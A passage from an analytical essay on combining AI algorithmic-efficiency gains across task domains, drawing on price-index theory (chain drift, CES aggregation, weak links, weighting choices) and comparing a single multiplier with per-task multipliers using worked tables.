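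An average that fails the test can show progress where there was none. Suppose a developer's new dataset doubles efficiency in programming and halves it in ordinary prose, and next year's dataset does the reverse. After two years, efficiency in both is back where it started. But the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so multiplying the two yearly means gives an apparent gain of 56%. The harmonic mean is 0.8 each year, which gives an apparent loss of 36%. Price statisticians call this error chain drift, and the IMF says it is often severe in data from shop tills, where sale prices fall and then recover. The best known training methods seldom get worse, but successive models from one company can easily gain on one skill and lose on another.

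Diewert generally favours comparing neighbouring years and multiplying the results, despite the risk of drift, provided that neighbouring years are more alike than distant ones. A fixed set of purchases eventually becomes too outdated to be worth pricing. The economist Irving Fisher said that using a common base year is like measuring two men from the floor to find which is taller, instead of standing them back to back.

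Efficiency gains can also be measured against a fixed base or from year to year. Gundlach and colleagues give growth rates of 63% and 0% for the same series of models, depending on the comparison. A fixed base such as the LSTM shows how much a method has helped developers as their budgets grew, while yearly comparisons show only what is new.

The Törnqvist index passes the circularity test when log prices and spending shares both change linearly over time, and nearly passes it when they change almost linearly. Many economic series come close to this, but AI efficiency often improves in jumps. A Törnqvist index of efficiency could therefore give a noticeably different result when calculated year by year than when calculated in one step.

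### When tasks depend on one another

All of these averages except the smallest gain let fast progress on one task make up for slow progress on another, but in practice it often can't. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call the slower task a weak link because it limits what the whole process can produce.

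A standard formula for this uses a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another. Suppose total output depends on the effective compute in each domain, and that doubling all of it doubles output. If the physical compute in each domain stays fixed, the unequal gains raise output as much as a uniform gain of

G = (Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

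Here wᵢ is the weight of domain i, and the weights add up to 1. When σ is infinite, one domain can fully replace another, and G is the arithmetic mean of the gains. G is the geometric mean when σ is 1 and the harmonic mean when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, G approaches the smallest gain.

A developer with separate systems can also move compute to wherever it is most useful. If compute was well divided to begin with and wᵢ is each domain's original share, the best new division gives

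G = (Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The table applies both formulas to gains of 1.7, 3.9 and 8 with equal weights.

| Elasticity σ | Compute fixed in each domain | Compute free to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Infinite (full substitution) | 4.5 | 8 |

With no substitution, the developer can exceed the limit of 1.7 by giving 61% of the compute to image classification, and every domain then advances 3.1-fold. With full substitution, it puts all the compute into Go. The developer of a general model is probably somewhere between the two columns, because changing the mix of training data shifts effort between skills, but most of the training run still improves all of them at once.

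When σ is low, the domain with the smallest gain has the most influence on G. With σ = 0.5 and compute fixed, G is 3.1. Doubling the gain in image classification from 1.7 to 3.4 raises G to 4.4, but doubling the gain in Go from 8 to 16 raises it only to 3.3, and even an infinite gain in Go would raise it only to 3.6. Smith makes the same point about computers with Amdahl's law. If two programs take equally long, making one infinitely fast only halves the total time. With the geometric mean, doubling any of the three gains raises G by 26%, and an infinite gain in any domain makes G infinite.

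Infinite gains are a problem when a model can do something that no older method could do with any amount of compute. Price statisticians face this problem whenever a new product appears. In theory, they should give the product a reservation price for the period before it existed, which is the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. The IMF objects that the constant-elasticity approach makes this price infinite, when a finite price is usually enough to deter buyers.

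For a new AI capability, the counterpart would be the most compute anyone would have been willing to use to get it a year earlier. That amount is finite even if the old method could never have worked, because beyond some amount of compute people would have hired a specialist or gone without. Using it would make a technical measure partly economic, and would require evidence about demand that no one has collected for AI capabilities.

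### Where the weights come from

So far every domain has had the same weight. According to the IMF, the economist John Maynard Keynes criticised equally weighted price indexes because they ignore how much each product matters to buyers. Changing the weights can matter more than changing the formula. With equal weights, switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean raised the combined gain from 3.1 to 4.5. Keeping the harmonic mean but giving Go 80% of the weight and the other two domains 10% each raises it from 3.1 to 5.4, while giving image classification the 80% lowers it to 2.0.

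Weighting each domain by the compute it uses is the natural choice for questions about compute bills, and it most closely matches the spending shares in a price index. This works well when each domain has its own system, but a company that trains one general model has no obvious way to tell what share of the training run went to translation. The company could look at what users ask the finished model to do, but that would show how compute is divided when running the model, not when training it.

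Weights based on compute also change as research interests shift. By 2018 the largest training runs had moved from images to games, so weights based on those runs would have given image classification almost no influence on the total. Hernandez and Brown suspect that heavily funded problems are the ones where researchers are already making progress. They suggest that an ideal measure might focus on the questions people consider most important.

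Even for one task, developers can see different gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over a decade, better methods gave a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP only about a 20-fold efficiency gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have brought. Developers with the largest budgets gained far more, because the gains from the biggest improvements grow with compute. An average weighted by compute mostly reflects those few developers, and it would be much lower if every developer counted equally.

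Economic value is a better weight for predicting growth or effects on jobs, but current revenue is a poor measure of it because companies earn money from what AI already does well. A task that AI can't yet do brings in no AI revenue, even if it is the weak link that limits everything else. According to Jones, faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. A forecast of growth should therefore weight tasks where AI is improving slowly by how much other work depends on them, and combine the gains using a low elasticity of substitution.

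Weights for a particular risk may have to favor the largest gain rather than the smallest. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it does other work badly. If any one of several skills would be enough to cause the harm, the largest gain among them matters most, as with a compute cap. If an attack requires several skills together, the slowest-improving skill is the limit, unless the attacker can supply it some other way.

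### One score or a list of multipliers

A capability index leaves the choice of weights to the statistical procedure that estimates each model's score from its benchmark results. A benchmark has more influence if it sharply separates strong models from weak ones and if many models have been tested on it, regardless of whether anyone cares about the task. The index that Zhu built for comparing prices includes two benchmarks designed to measure economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They barely affect the result because only 11 models in the data had scores on one and 12 on the other, and neither helps to link older models to newer ones.

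A single score therefore introduces hidden weights, as well as the problem of converting points into compute. Readers can't change those weights without refitting the whole index.

The alternative is to publish a separate multiplier for each kind of task. Smith acknowledged in 1988 that many people thought only a series of numbers could represent a computer's performance accurately, but expected people to use single numbers anyway. Gundlach and colleagues come close to recommending this for AI, arguing that algorithmic progress is better understood along several axes, including efficiency, stability, capability and deployment cost. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training without changing the number of operations.

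A list of gains would need more than one entry even for a single task, because someone studying algorithms needs a different number from someone planning a budget. Hernandez and Brown contrast their tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency at ResNet-50's accuracy with a public contest that had the same target, where the cost in dollars fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The cost fell further because the contestants also benefited from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

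To be usable, each multiplier would have to be reported with its task, target, reference algorithm, amount of compute and dates. A policymaker concerned about cyberattacks could then look up the multiplier for programming, and an economist could weight the domains by value. Nobody would have to agree on the weights in advance, and readers could see when the evidence for a domain is a single measurement from eight years ago.

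Listing a separate multiplier for each task has disadvantages. A forecasting model with one software term can't use forty multipliers, and readers may pick whichever one suits their argument. Statistical agencies deal with a similar problem by publishing separate indexes for food, clothing and transport alongside the total. AI researchers could do the same for language, vision and programming. If the weights are based on last year's compute, averaging within each group and then across groups gives the same saving as averaging all the tasks at once.

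### Testing the case for one multiplier

The main argument for a single multiplier is that it is simple and roughly right when gains carry over from one domain to another. If every domain improved by the same factor, every average in this section would equal that factor. Smith's comparison of the means shows that they differ more as the results diverge. For speeds of 1 and 2, the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means are 1.33, 1.41 and 1.5. For speeds of 1 and 1,000, they are 2, 32 and 500.

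The gap between the harmonic and arithmetic means is therefore a rough check on whether one number can adequately summarize the gains. Price statisticians use a similar check. The economist Robert Hill, for example, measured how different two countries' prices were by the ratio between their Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. The table compares the harmonic and arithmetic means of gains from earlier sections, with equal weights.

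| Gains | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic ÷ harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed Shampoo on eight workloads | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.1 |
| Yearly gains in vision, translation and Go | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Selected training text, on school science and on pronouns | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

(The first row counts the workload on which both Shampoo and the baseline missed the target as a tie.)

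A single multiplier summarises the optimiser's gains well, since all three means are about 1.4 and differ by less than the usual uncertainty in such measurements. It is a poor summary of the gains from selected training text, where any of the averages would mislead a developer interested in only one of the two tests in the last row. That row uses the largest and smallest gains from the experiment, so it exaggerates the typical spread.

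The middle row is the closest to how forecasters use effective compute, and over one year the defence holds up fairly well there too. The uncertainty in the individual measurements is as large as the difference between the means. If efficiency in vision doubles every nine months instead of every 16, the yearly gain rises from 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold and the harmonic mean from 3.1 to 3.9. That increase is larger than the one from switching to the geometric mean. Growth in physical compute also hides part of the error. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute rises a million-fold in 5.4 years with a yearly efficiency gain of 3.1-fold, and in 4.7 years with a gain of 4.5-fold.

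Over longer periods the defence fails unless the fastest-improving domains change over time. When the same domains stay fastest, the gap between the means grows every year. After five years at the rates in the example, the arithmetic mean is about 270 times the harmonic mean. If the fastest domains change, the differences partly cancel and a single rate remains a fair summary. Finding out which case holds requires repeated measurements on the same tasks, but most of the domains in the opening table have only one or two measurements.

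The check can also pass when the gains differ widely. Diewert warns that the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes may agree even though individual prices have changed by very different amounts. This happens when people buy everything in the same proportions as before. A developer who moved compute towards the slow domains until all of them advanced equally would find a 3.1-fold gain with either set of weights, even though the gains in individual domains ranged from 1.7-fold to 8-fold. Anyone using the check should therefore also look at the separate gains.
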